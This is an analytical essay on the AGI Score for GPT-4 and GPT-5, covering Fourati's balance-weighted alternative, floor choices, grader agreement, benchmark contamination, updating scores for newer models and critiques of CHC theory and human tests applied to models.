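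Fourati argues for penalising imbalance partly from engineering, where one weak component can limit a whole machine, and partly from psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and he cites research on children in which limits on working memory and speed constrained reasoning. The engineering comparison is persuasive for some tasks. The psychological evidence is weaker support for the formula, because two abilities can be correlated without one limiting the other, for example if the same underlying cause improves both. Even if such limits hold in people, GPT-5 reached full marks in mathematics with no memory storage, so at least some of its abilities don't depend on each other in this way.

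### What happens at zero

Both models score zero for memory storage, and GPT-4 also scores zero in three other domains. A single zero makes the product of all the scores zero, so the geometric mean is zero as well, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing every zero with 0.000001, which he says can represent the smallest detectable competence.

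Without that constant, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of 16%. Fourati's text describes the geometric mean as close to zero for both models, but this is true only of GPT-4's. He defines his formula for scores from 0 to 100, but on that scale a floor of 0.000001 gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. Scores from 0 to 1 give the 16% in his results, so he presumably used that scale.

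GPT-5's later profile, which totals 57%, shows how the choice of floor affects the result. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of all ten domain scores, written as fractions from 0 to 1. The nine scores above zero contribute a factor of 0.61. The floor replaces the remaining zero and contributes its own tenth root, which is 0.25 for a floor of 0.000001 and 0.63 for a floor of 0.01. The geometric mean is therefore about 15% with the lower floor and 39% with the higher one, although GPT-5's abilities are the same in both cases.

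The area under the curve is less fragile than the geometric mean:

| Value used in place of zero | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area | GPT-4, area |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exactly zero | 0% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% | 12% |

Fourati's 24% becomes 23% for the corrected profile, and it is almost the same whether the floor is one millionth or zero, because most of the area comes from exponents well above zero, where one very low score has a limited effect. But a floor of 1% raises GPT-5's area to 36%. GPT-5 still scores about three times as high as GPT-4, so his comparison between the models is more robust than either percentage.

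The choice of floor matters because a zero on the AGI Score can mean anything from no ability to a near miss on every test. The smallest step is one point, or 10% of a domain. A floor near zero is reasonable for storage, since a model with fixed weights and no stored notes can't remember an earlier session. It is much less reasonable for GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 got most of the questions right on some logic tests but didn't reach the pass marks, yet Fourati's calculation treats it as having one millionth of a human's reasoning ability.

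The same difficulty affects his claim that 24% is an upper bound. He also applies the geometric mean inside each domain, to the scores for its parts, and many results drop sharply. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% if the parts keep their weights and to 5% if they count equally. Its hearing and speed scores fall almost to zero.

The reasoning score falls mostly because of one missing point, for adaptation. With a floor of 0.01 instead of 0.000001, the weighted figure would be 48% rather than 19%. It was already doubtful that this point should be missing, given how well older models did at card sorting, and a formula that magnifies the lowest scores also magnifies any mistakes in them.

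### One point of memory

The treatment of zero also affects how much an improvement raises the overall score. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor, labelled "GPT-6?", that matches GPT-5 except for a 30% score in memory storage. Its AGI Score would be 61%, compared with GPT-5's 58%. He reports only that the area would increase substantially, but his formula gives about 55%, compared with GPT-5's 24%.

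Most of that increase comes from the first point. The results below start from the same 58% profile and keep his floor of 0.000001:

| Change to GPT-5 | AGI Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 24% |
| One point for memory storage | 59% | 49% |
| Three points for memory storage | 61% | 55% |
| Full marks for speed | 65% | 27% |

One point for memory storage, perhaps for recalling a phone number two days later, would raise GPT-5's score on Fourati's measure far more than seven extra points for speed. That may seem about right to anyone who thinks GPT-5's main problem is its total lack of lasting memory. But giving a little memory to a system that had none wouldn't make it twice as capable at most of the things people use it for.

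It also makes the measure very sensitive to rules that Hendrycks and colleagues left open. If a grader counted ChatGPT's built-in memory feature as part of the system, and GPT-5 earned one point as a result, its AGI Score would rise by one percentage point and its area by about 25 points.

### The example with 17 benchmarks

Fourati intends his method for any collection of tests, not just the ten CHC-based domains. As a second example, he uses 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. They cover academic questions, mathematics, coding, the use of software tools, charts, video and long documents. Of the four models he compares, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest curve at every exponent, and the area under its curve is 67%.

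He doesn't state the other three areas in figures, but the benchmark scores he lists are enough to calculate the two ends of each curve:

| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 7% |

The lower three models have similar averages, but GPT-5.1 falls behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the harmonic mean. Fourati would say that the harmonic mean exposes a weakness that the average hides. In one sense it does, because GPT-5.1 scores only 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 36.2%. That difference would matter to someone choosing a model to operate a computer.

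GPT-5.1's other very low score is 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of exceptionally hard competition problems. Without these two benchmarks, its harmonic mean would be 52% instead of 11%. The model scores 94% on AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, so it doesn't lack mathematical ability. Most well-educated adults would also score close to zero on MathArena Apex. The low score reflects the difficulty of the questions, but it reduces the harmonic mean as much as a missing ability would.

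This is a bigger problem for mixed benchmarks than for the AGI Score, whose pass marks are all meant to be at roughly human level. Gemini 3 Pro's 67% also can't be compared with GPT-5's 24%. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session, so a zero for storage doesn't lower any model's score. Fourati accepts this limitation, writing that no percentage can represent progress toward AGI unless the tests cover all the essential abilities, and that any result applies only to what the tests covered.

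### Does 24% fit better with other tests?

As outside evidence for his measure, Fourati compares its scores with results on two other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out unfamiliar rules, GPT-5 solved about 18% in its "Pro" version and about 10% in its "High" setting. He argues that his 24% for GPT-5 matches these results much better than 58% does. For GPT-4, he compares his 7% with a score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

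The numbers are closer, but there is little reason to expect them to match. The ARC-AGI-2 score is the percentage of puzzles solved, while the AGI score is an average of ten domains that include spelling, remembering names and keeping a rhythm. ARC-AGI-2 tests mainly reasoning and vision, and its designers made it hard for the AI systems of the time, so a lower score on it doesn't mean that the more generous measure is wrong.

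The outcome also depends on which test is chosen. Among Fourati's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's scores range from 1% to 94%. A supporter of the ordinary average could claim, on equally weak evidence, that GPT-5's 57% closely matches GPT-5.1's 61.6% on a test of long documents or its 50.8% on a test of factual accuracy.

ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen too far for the match to last. Fourati lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 31.1%, and in 2026 models passed 90%. On his measure, a model with zero for memory storage can have an area of at most about 38%, even with full marks in the other nine domains, which is the case Hendrycks and colleagues use as a warning.

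A model could therefore solve nearly all the puzzles and still get less than 40%. This means that the agreement in 2025 was largely a coincidence, and that the case for Fourati's measure has to depend on the argument about weak links. The gap between the two scores doesn't show that his measure is wrong, because a high score on puzzles isn't general intelligence either.

### Choosing between the two measures

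The sum measures how much of this list of human abilities the system has. It is easy to check, and a one-point change always has the same effect, but it is a poor guide to whether the system has a serious gap. Fourati's measure mostly reflects such gaps and falls sharply whenever a domain is close to zero. However, it needs an arbitrary floor and an arbitrary range of exponents, and very few readers could say what a score of 24% means without looking up the formula.

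A hypothetical model that scored exactly 50% in every domain would have an AGI Score of 50%, below GPT-5's 57%. But its area would also be 50%, more than twice GPT-5's. GPT-5 would be the better choice for solving a hard mathematics problem in one sitting, since that takes little long-term memory and no musical ability. The more balanced model might do better at a job that lasted several months and depended on remembering colleagues, decisions and past mistakes.

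Neither formula accounts for which abilities a task needs, or how much worse a model does the task when it lacks one of them. Researchers could study this directly, for example by giving the same model different amounts of memory and measuring how its work changes. Without such evidence, choosing an exponent means guessing how much weaknesses matter, and using the ordinary average means guessing that they matter no more than the points lost. A separate problem is that both formulas treat equal differences in domain scores as equal differences in ability.

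The sum seems better for tracking models over time because it is simpler and a doubtful zero can't dominate it. But it shouldn't appear alone. Fourati recommends reporting the ordinary average together with his measure, and says no single number can capture general intelligence. The lowest domain score would be a simpler addition than Fourati's measure because it needs no floor or exponent. GPT-5's result would then read "57%, with a low of 0% for memory storage".

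## Repeating the score and applying it to newer models

The AGI Score can track AI progress only if different graders get similar results for the same model and somebody keeps grading new models. Hendrycks and colleagues explain how to grade a model but publish little of the evidence behind their grades for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In August 2026, ten months after the paper came out, the project's website still showed scores for only those two models.

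### What another grader has to work with

Anyone who wants to repeat the assessment can start from the paper, which lists every task with its points and gives examples, many with answers. It also links to files for graders, including recordings of voices and drum patterns, slideshows, and documents with deliberate typos.

The standards for passing are less complete. The 100 points divide roughly as follows:

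| What the grader has to go on | Points | Where |
|---|---:|---|
| A numerical pass mark that outsiders can apply | 41 | Most of general knowledge, reading and writing; much of mathematics and reasoning; speech transcription; hallucination |
| Pass marks for two of five tasks | 4 | Visual perception |
| A percentile on private puzzles | 4 | Induction |
| A comparison with educated adults, without their results | 15 | Speed; most of fluency |
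| A description and examples only | 36 | Most of memory storage and working memory; music; generating images; calculus; culture |

A model can earn only 20 of the 41 points in the first row through test results alone, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. These points cover the school exams in science, social science and history, sentence-level reading, essay writing, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, deduction, card sorting and the dual n-back test, where the pass mark is 85%. For the rest, the pass mark is only a minimum or a sign of ability, and the grader still has to question the model by hand.

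Scoring the 15 points for matching an educated adult requires human data. To judge whether a model finds mismatched names in two lists fast enough, a grader has to know how long people take, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no times. A careful grader would have to recruit some educated adults and time them. Many cases will be obvious, though, since a model that copies text a hundred times faster than a typist passes whatever the human average is.

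Outsiders can't repeat the induction test in its original form, because its Raven's puzzles are private. The paper links to a document with examples, so another grader could write similar puzzles. They would need results from a large group of people to work out the percentiles.

The biggest gap is in the results, where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the points for each part of each domain but not the models' answers or their accuracies on the named tests. They also don't say how many people graded the models, how often the graders agreed, or how large an error to expect in the totals.

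Suppose a second group graded GPT-5 and got 52%. They might have graded more strictly or asked harder questions, or OpenAI might have changed the product in the meantime. With only the published scores to compare against, the group could see which parts of the score differed but would struggle to find out why.

### How much depends on the grader

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for disagreement between graders. They write that anyone can assess by hand whether a model solves the tasks, and that different people could publish their own estimates of the AGI Score. They add that "people can decide whether they find the grader's judgment reasonable."

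This is a sensible position for a definition that has to outlast particular benchmarks. It treats a score as somebody's estimate, which other people can examine and dispute. But to judge whether a grader was reasonable, readers have to see what the model did. The paper doesn't show this for GPT-4 or GPT-5, so its own scores for them don't meet the standard very well.

Two people could fairly easily measure how much graders disagree by grading the same model independently and comparing their decisions on each point. The percentage of decisions on which they agree can be misleading, because graders who award most of the points will often agree by chance. If each awards 90% of the points at random, they will both award a point 81% of the time and both withhold it 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time.

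Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two such graders agreed on 91% of their decisions, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Without such a study, the likely size of the error is a guess. If two graders disagreed only on a quarter of the 36 points that have just descriptions and examples, and the same grader was always more generous, their totals would differ by nine points. That could easily reverse the order of two models released a few months apart, though it wouldn't put the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in doubt.

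Chance also affects the tests with numerical pass marks. If a model would answer 86% of questions correctly in the long run and needs more than 85% to pass, it will pass a 100-question test only a little more than half the time. With 1,000 questions, it will pass about four times in five. Since most pass marks have no partial credit, a little luck can decide a whole point or several. The largest step is for hallucination, where a model with a 5.1% rate gets none of the four points and a model with a 4.9% rate can get all of them.

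Running each test several times and reporting the spread would show which points a model earns consistently. A grader could also publish a range instead of a single total, counting doubtful points as failures for the low end and as passes for the high end.

### Contamination

A model may also pass a test because its training data contained the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar or identical to the target tests.

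The two suggested checks, rewording a question and asking a similar one, catch different kinds of memorisation. Rewording exposes a model that has memorised the exact text. A model that has memorised the answer may still pass, so the grader also needs to change the problem. The answer to the overbooked flight problem is 0.1875. If the grader cut each uncertain passenger's chance of turning up from one in two to one in three, the answer would become 11/243, or about 0.045. A model that still answers 0.1875 has probably remembered the problem instead of solving it.

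Neither check would show whether a model learned the method from hundreds of near-identical exercises. This hardly matters for mathematics, because students learn it the same way, but it matters much more for on-the-spot reasoning, where the problems are supposed to be unfamiliar.

A model trained in 2026 may well have had the paper in its training data, an advantage GPT-5 didn't have. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the paper appeared, so GPT-5 can't have learned the examples from it, although some of them come from older textbooks, competitions and datasets. The newer model could have learned from the paper that the right response to the question about Napoleon's South African campaign is that there wasn't one, and that "Magmoor Caverns" isn't a famous piece of music. Anyone grading such a model should use the published examples as a guide to writing new questions, not as the test.

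The film questions have a similar problem. For the working-memory point, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest showing the model *Wicked* and asking who took credit for levitating Nessarose. They give no point to a model that can't process the film, but a model that can process it might still answer from a plot summary in its training data.

The long-term storage test requires the short story to be new but describes the film only as "a movie". If the film is famous, a model could answer questions about it two days later without remembering the viewing. A grader would need an unreleased film, or one too recent or obscure for the model to already know the plot.

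Contamination is least worrying where the grader can invent the material, because training data can't contain a newly invented phone number, cipher or set of fictional people. Most of the storage tests work this way, as do the short lists for working memory. Fixed public tests are most at risk. SimpleQA's answers are especially tempting to train on, because a company could bring its model closer to four points without making it more reliable on other facts.

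Private questions, such as the Raven's sets, are safer than public ones. But a grader who sends them to a model through a company's service gives the company a copy, so the sets may become less secure with each use.

### Why GPT-5's score went from 58% to 57%

The only change to a published AGI Score so far is the point that GPT-5 lost in working memory. The tables in the two versions of the paper compare as follows:

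| GPT-5 | First version | Later version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working memory, in the summary table | 5 | 4 |
| Working memory, adding up its parts | 4 | 4 |
| The other nine domains together | 53 | 53 |
| AGI Score | 58% | 57% |

The parts add up to four in both versions, so the first version's summary table didn't match the detailed results. The change therefore looks like a correction to an adding or copying mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain it in the paper, and nothing in the tables suggests that they retested GPT-5 or scored it more strictly.

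The correction is also incomplete. The later version gives 57% in its abstract and summary table but still gives 58% in its discussion section. Both figures are therefore still in use, and the difference between them doesn't mean that GPT-5 got worse. 57% is the figure that matches the detailed results, and Hendrycks and colleagues also use it on the project's website.

The one-point mistake makes little difference to the conclusions. Readers could find it because the scores for each part were public and could be added up, but they have no way to find a similar mistake in how the authors marked the models' answers.

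### Scores for models after GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues have not updated their AGI Scores regularly, so their published evidence on the pace of progress consists of scores for one model from 2023 and one from 2025.

Anyone may grade a model, so a later score may not come from the original authors. An unofficial score means little without the grader's name, the exact model and settings, the tools enabled, and the tests used to award each point. Readers also need to know whether the grader tested the model or estimated its abilities from a company's announcements.

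Fourati's 61% for "GPT-6?" is for an imaginary model, and his 67% for Gemini 3 Pro comes from a different formula and different tests. Neither is an AGI Score for a real model released after GPT-5, though both are easy to mistake for one.

### What new results on the named tests could change

A quick way to update the score might be to compare the pass marks in the paper with the benchmark results that companies publish for each new model. This works for parts of the score. The table shows what a newer model could gain from eight of the named tests if it matched GPT-5 on everything else.

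| Test | Pass mark | GPT-5's points for that part | Most a newer model could add |
|---|---|---:|---|
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate below 5%, without tools | 0 of 4 | 4 |
| VSI-Bench and MindCube Tiny | Above 80% and above 90% | Probably 0 of 1 | 1, if it passes both |
| CharXiv, ERQA and ClockBench | Above 80% on each | 0 of 2 | 2, if it also passes SPACE and SpatialViz-Bench |
| IntPhys 2 | Above 85% | 2 of 4 | 2, if it is also proficient at the other four perception tasks |
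| LongBench v2 | Above 55% | 1 of 1 | 0 |

A high score on MindCube Tiny alone wouldn't earn the location point in working memory. The second requirement is VSI-Bench, which asks where things are in rooms filmed on video.

The gains add up to nine points at most. A model that passed all eight tests, met the additional conditions and otherwise matched GPT-5 would have an AGI Score of 66%. LongBench v2 can't add to the score because GPT-5 already has the point for long documents.

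Published results don't always fit the paper's conditions. The MindCube score that Khoja and Hiscott reported for GPT-5 isn't quite comparable with the pass mark, which is for the smaller Tiny version. Such mismatches are common when a grader relies on other people's results. For example, a company may have turned on web search for SimpleQA, which would make its result useless for the AGI Score.

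Filling in the table with a new model's results wouldn't produce a new total, partly because most of these marks are only minimum requirements. A model with a hallucination rate of 3% on SimpleQA meets one requirement for the four points, but a grader still has to check that it doesn't invent people's biographies or accept false claims about Napoleon.

GPT-5 already has 18 or 19 of the 20 points that a model can earn through public test results alone. The only points left to gain this way are for card sorting and possibly the dual n-back test. For almost all the other points GPT-5 lacks, a person has to test the model and judge whether it earns them.

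These eight tests also leave out 34 of the 43 points GPT-5 missed: ten for memory storage, seven for speed, five more for working memory, four for hearing and eight elsewhere. Results on charts and clocks can't show how many of these points a newer model has gained.

A grader also can't safely assume that a new model keeps all the points GPT-5 had, especially if another company made it. Even a model that was far better at reasoning would lose GPT-5's two points for generating images if it couldn't produce them, and two more for natural speech if it couldn't speak.

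The table omits some well-known results because the paper sets no pass mark for them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the ARC-AGI puzzles as related to induction and the third version of ARC-AGI as related to adaptation, but don't convert results on either into points. The models that solved over 90% of ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 therefore don't automatically get full marks for induction. A grader could accept the result as evidence, since the proposal allows the best tests available at the time, but would have to decide what percentile of people it corresponds to.

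### Testing memory in a newer model

Memory storage could change the total more than any other domain, and benchmark tables are least informative about it. None of its ten points has a named dataset. Linking names with faces, voices or biographies is worth two points, and the other eight tasks are worth one each. The only numerical standard is 90% for recalling a list of words.

A grader has to run the tests before awarding these points, even if a company has announced that its product now remembers earlier conversations. The grader should also report what the product had saved, since saved notes might count as an outside tool.

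GPT-5's most striking zero was in long-term memory storage, which is one of the easiest domains to test by hand. To check whether that score still applies to the latest models, someone with an ordinary subscription could invent five people, describe them to the model on Monday, use it for other work all week, and ask about them in a new session the following Monday. The test would take little of the grader's time and require no licensed exam, private puzzles or comparison group. Contamination couldn't affect the result, because the people are invented.

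The best way to do a full update would be to grade the new model and GPT-5 together, if GPT-5 is still available. The same people would ask both models the same new questions and grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model gave each one. A strict grader would be strict with both, so the difference between the two scores would be more reliable than either total. Grading GPT-5 again would also show how closely a second group of graders could reproduce its original score of 57%.

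## Judging what the percentage measures

If a second group of graders also gave GPT-5 57%, that would show that the score is repeatable. It wouldn't show that the score measures general intelligence. To treat 57% as a statement about how near GPT-5 is to AGI, a reader has to accept roughly four claims:

1. CHC theory describes human mental abilities well.
2. Tests that measure those abilities in people measure the same abilities in AI models.
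3. The ten domains cover what a general intelligence needs.
4. The points add up, so the missing ones show how far a model is from AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their argument in this form, and they qualify parts of it. But the percentage means less if any of the four claims is false.

### Criticisms of CHC theory

Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to two 2019 articles on the strengths and limitations of CHC, one by Canivez and Youngstrom and one by Wasserman. Psychologists in that debate made some basic criticisms:

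- The theory describes which test results go together but does little to explain why.
- It doesn't make predictions that researchers could test.
- It is too closely tied to one test battery, the Woodcock-Johnson.
- Independent researchers haven't consistently found the same factors.
- Nobody has shown that it helps to identify pupils with learning disorders or to teach them.

The last criticism matters a lot to school psychologists but hardly at all for scoring AI. The criticism about independent replication is more relevant, because the AGI Score takes its domains from CHC's broad abilities. If two of those abilities are really one, the score counts it twice. The lack of explanation also matters, because Hendrycks and colleagues write that models have deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery", but factor analysis finds patterns in test results and doesn't reveal the machinery that produces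 them.

McGrew answers some of this in a 2023 article, where he reports an analysis that supports Carroll's view that his own three-level model represents human intelligence more accurately than two prominent alternatives. The analysis is evidence for broad abilities below a general factor, but McGrew helped develop CHC, so it doesn't settle the complaint about independent replication.

*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) also uses a method that doesn't assume hidden factors. A network model links two tests directly if their results are still correlated after allowing for all the other tests. This is a reasonable response to the worry that CHC depends too much on factor analysis. But the data came from people aged 9 to 19 who had taken the Woodcock-Johnson, so the analysis doesn't make the theory any less dependent on that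 battery.

The AGI Score uses CHC as a checklist of abilities and ignores both the loadings and *g*, so these disputes affect it less than they might seem to. A checklist can be useful even if psychologists disagree about why its items go together or whether it should have eight headings or ten. If CHC describes people well, that is enough reason to use it to decide what to test, but it is weak evidence for claims about what is missing inside a model.

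### Giving human tests to models

Factor analysis depends on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Suppose everyone in a study can remember what they did an hour ago. They would all get the same score on a test of this, so their scores would correlate with nothing and contribute to no factor, no matter how much their other abilities depended on this memory.

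Human test batteries may therefore leave out abilities that people take for granted and machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this with questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, which would hardly distinguish one educated adult from another. But they couldn't have used the statistics behind CHC to decide which questions of this kind to add.

The same test can also measure different things in a person and a model. When a person repeats a list of digits, the test measures how much they can hold in mind after the sound has gone. A language model still has the whole list in its context window, so the test mostly measures whether it can copy. A child who can't count the letters in "raspberry" probably can't spell it, whereas GPT-4 had trouble because it processes text as tokens, which often contain several letters.

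Psychologists call the missing requirement measurement invariance, which means that a given score reflects the same level of the same ability in every group that takes the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a century of use has shown that examiners can give these tests in a standard way, but not that the tests measure the same property in machines or that scores mean the same thing for models with different designs.

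One way to study this is to repeat the psychologists' method with models in place of people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis used 19 models with results on five tests. Two of these tests, GSM8K and MATH, are also named in the AGI Score. The others are MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions).

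Krakauer calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the five scores that captures the most variation between models. If it captures a large share of that variation, models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them.

| Test-takers | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---:|
| People, on typical mental tests | 40–60% |
| All 19 models | 90% |
| All 19 models, after removing the trend over time | 77% |
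| Seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% |
| Seven models from April to September 2024 | 77% |

Some of the 90% arises because later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, just as shoe size and vocabulary go together among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still captured 77%, more than is usual in people.

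This still doesn't show that the models have a single underlying ability. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent of one another like the people in a psychologist's sample. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, build each one to improve on the last, and know which benchmarks the models will be tested on. Krakauer also describes an earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They concluded that "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the tests measured.

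The fall from 92% to 77% is the "fall of G" in Krakauer's title. He attributes it to laboratories beginning to specialise after using much the same methods. That is plausible, but each period has only seven models, and some of the fall could come from models nearing full marks on the easier tests, which leaves little variation to analyse. For the period after September 2024, he had only four models, too few to test whether a second factor had appeared.

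Krakauer also removed the first component and found that MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated, at 0.59, as were GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. Tests from different pairs were negatively correlated. This grouping doesn't match the AGI Score, which puts MATH and GSM8K in the same domain.

Krakauer takes the negative correlations to mean that strength in one kind of task reduces strength in another. This conclusion is doubtful because the method itself produces negative correlations. All five tests have almost the same weight in the first component, so once that component is removed, each model's five remaining values must add up to nearly zero, and if one is positive, others have to be negative. With five tests, this alone pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The grouping into pairs is more interesting than the negative correlations, but it comes from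 only 19 models.

The most useful result for the AGI Score is that knowledge, mathematics, science and coding scores are strongly correlated across models. This gives some support to merging knowledge, language and mathematics into one domain, which would lower GPT-5's score to 47%. But the five benchmarks don't test hearing, lasting memory or speed. Even if they had tested memory storage, a zero shared by every model couldn't have shown up in the analysis, because there would be no variation between models.

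Human abilities tend to go together, so a psychologist can often use one test result to predict another. This pattern doesn't seem to hold for models outside text. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and zero for manipulating the separate sounds in words, which would be a very strange combination in a person with normal hearing. Because a grader can't safely predict one of a model's scores from another, testing each ability separately is sensible, even though the tests may not measure quite what they measure in people.

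Krakauer's work also shows that "general intelligence" has two meanings here. In psychology, the term describes how abilities correlate across many individuals, and Krakauer cites evidence of such a general factor, *g*, even in mice. The AGI Score instead counts how many abilities one system has, so a model's 57% does not measure *g*.

### Does every AGI have to score 100%?

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their list of abilities isn't exhaustive. It leaves out physical skills and some things that people expect from an intelligent colleague. For example, none of the ten domains tests whether a model will point out, without being asked, that a request is a mistake. One critic of the paper describes asking a model to reorganise some code. The model followed the instructions exactly, made the code more confusing, and said the change was a bad idea only when the critic asked.

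The same critic asks whether Hendrycks and colleagues are claiming that some AGIs would score 100%, or that all of them would. Three claims are worth separating here:

| Claim | What it would allow someone to conclude |
|---|---|
| Some AGIs score 100% | Very little about any particular system |
| Every system that scores 100% is an AGI | That a system with full marks qualifies |
| Every AGI scores 100% | That a system below 100%, such as GPT-5, doesn't qualify |

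The paper says that GPT-5's score reveals a "substantial gap" before AGI. That follows only if a system must close this gap to count as AGI.

To show that an AGI might fail the test, the critic borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The Tines are wolf-like animals, and one alone is no cleverer than a wolf. In packs of four or five, they exchange thoughts through high-pitched sound and become one person, who can converse with a human. An artificial version might consist of four stupid parts that together think like a person. The critic believes that such a system would fail, because the test treats a mind as a single unit and requires graders to switch parts of it off.

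The ban on outside tools doesn't rule out a system with several parts, and the GPT-5 that the authors graded was made of several models and a router. A grader who treated the whole pack as the system could give it full marks. The example is more useful as a warning that the verdict could depend on what the grader counts as part of the system.

A person deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for hearing and the two for remembering sounds, but few people would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to remember a conversation the next day, yet reason perfectly well during it. If these people have general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require a score of 100%.

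Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are defining a standard for AI, not deciding which people are intelligent. They ask whether a system matches a well-educated adult in all the abilities they test, and a system that can't hear doesn't. They also argue that humans are the "only existing example of general intelligence", so any concrete test has to start from what people can do. A list of abilities based on imagined minds would have much less evidence behind it.

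Humans are our only example of general intelligence, which is a good reason to start with human abilities. That example can show that a set of abilities is enough for general intelligence. But the paper also needs every general intelligence to have the same set, and one example can't show that, just as someone who had seen only one kind of bridge couldn't tell which of its parts every bridge needs. So it is much safer to call a system that scores 100% an AGI than to say that a system that scores 90% can't be one.

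Someone can still adopt the stricter rule as a convention. "AGI" would then mean roughly "an AI with the full range of a very capable person's mental abilities", and a score below 100% would mean that the system lacked part of that range. It would be a mistake to infer more from the score, such as that the system couldn't run a company, do original science or be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining several other kinds of powerful AI that could arrive before AGI.

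### Is 57% more than half of anything?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that current models can solve "roughly half of these often-simple assessments", which describes how the models do on the test. Saying that GPT-5 has gone more than half the way to AGI also assumes that each percentage point is an equal step toward AGI.

Equal numbers of points on the AGI Score can require very unequal amounts of research. GPT-5 has already earned the one point for letters and words, while Khoja and Hiscott expect that earning the one point for remembering a story will take a breakthrough. The percentage therefore doesn't show how much of the research is done, just as a hiker who has passed 57 of 100 irregularly spaced markers might have walked a tenth of the trail or nine-tenths of it.

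The points also have no fixed order of difficulty. Most adults can easily remember a colleague's name the next day, which GPT-5 could not do without outside help, but many would fail the multivariable calculus questions that GPT-5 can answer. An order based on difficulty for people would place some of the points GPT-5 lacks among the easiest, and one based on difficulty for AI developers would change whenever somebody found a better method.

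Standard intelligence tests avoid some of this problem by comparing people with one another. An IQ of 100 is the average for a person's age group, and psychologists don't describe someone with that score as twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 50. The AGI Score has no comparison group, and its percentage is a share of a list of tasks.

The meaning of a score from 0 to 100 depends on its endpoints. Krakauer's paper also uses such a scale, with 0 for the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, and 100 for the strongest, o1-preview. GPT-4 scores 58, almost the same as GPT-5's AGI Score, but this only places GPT-4 a little over halfway between the weakest and strongest models in his sample. The scale doesn't measure how close any of them was to a human.

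The AGI Score can still show whether a model is improving, since a model that keeps all its points and gains some can do more of the listed tasks than before. But the score alone can't show whether moving from 57% to 67% is as big an advance as moving from 27% to 37%, or whether the last ten points will take longer than the first 90.

### What would a person score?

Testing some people would be the obvious way to give the scale meaning, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report a total for anyone. A score of 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, not the level of a typical graduate. This can be true even though they say the definition covers abilities "frequently possessed by well-educated individuals", because each ability may be common even if very few people have them all.

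The speed domain shows this most clearly. Each of its ten points requires at least the average speed of a well-educated adult, and roughly half of such adults are slower than that on any one test. If their results on the ten tests were unrelated, only about one in 1,000 would pass them all. The real proportion must be higher because people who are quick at one task tend to be quick at others, but most well-educated adults would still miss at least one point.

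Five of the six fluency points also depend on matching a typical educated adult. Together with the speed points, that makes 15 points, of which a randomly chosen educated adult should earn seven or eight on average. GPT-5 earns seven, three for speed and apparently four for fluency. It is therefore about level with the average educated adult on these parts of the score, even though it has less than half of the points.

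GPT-5 reaches seven in a very different way from a person, but the comparison still shows that the average educated adult may not score 100%, so the gap between them may not be 43 points.

People would lose points elsewhere too. Few adults reach the 90th percentile needed for full marks in induction, and few could get a 5 on six AP exams without preparing. Hardly anybody can produce a short video without tools. But most people would do far better than GPT-5 at remembering a story, keeping a beat or finding someone in a crowded picture.

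This isn't enough to estimate the human total, but that total is almost certainly well below 100%. If it were 75%, GPT-5's 57% would look much closer to human level. GPT-5 still wouldn't be similar to a person, because their points would come from different parts of the test.

To find the average human score with less effort, researchers could give the exams to one group of volunteers, the memory tests to another and the speed tests to a third. If all the groups come from the same population, the average total is the sum of the averages for the parts. Researchers would need the same people to take every test only if they also wanted to know how much totals vary, or how many people reach 100%.

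### How the definition compares with others

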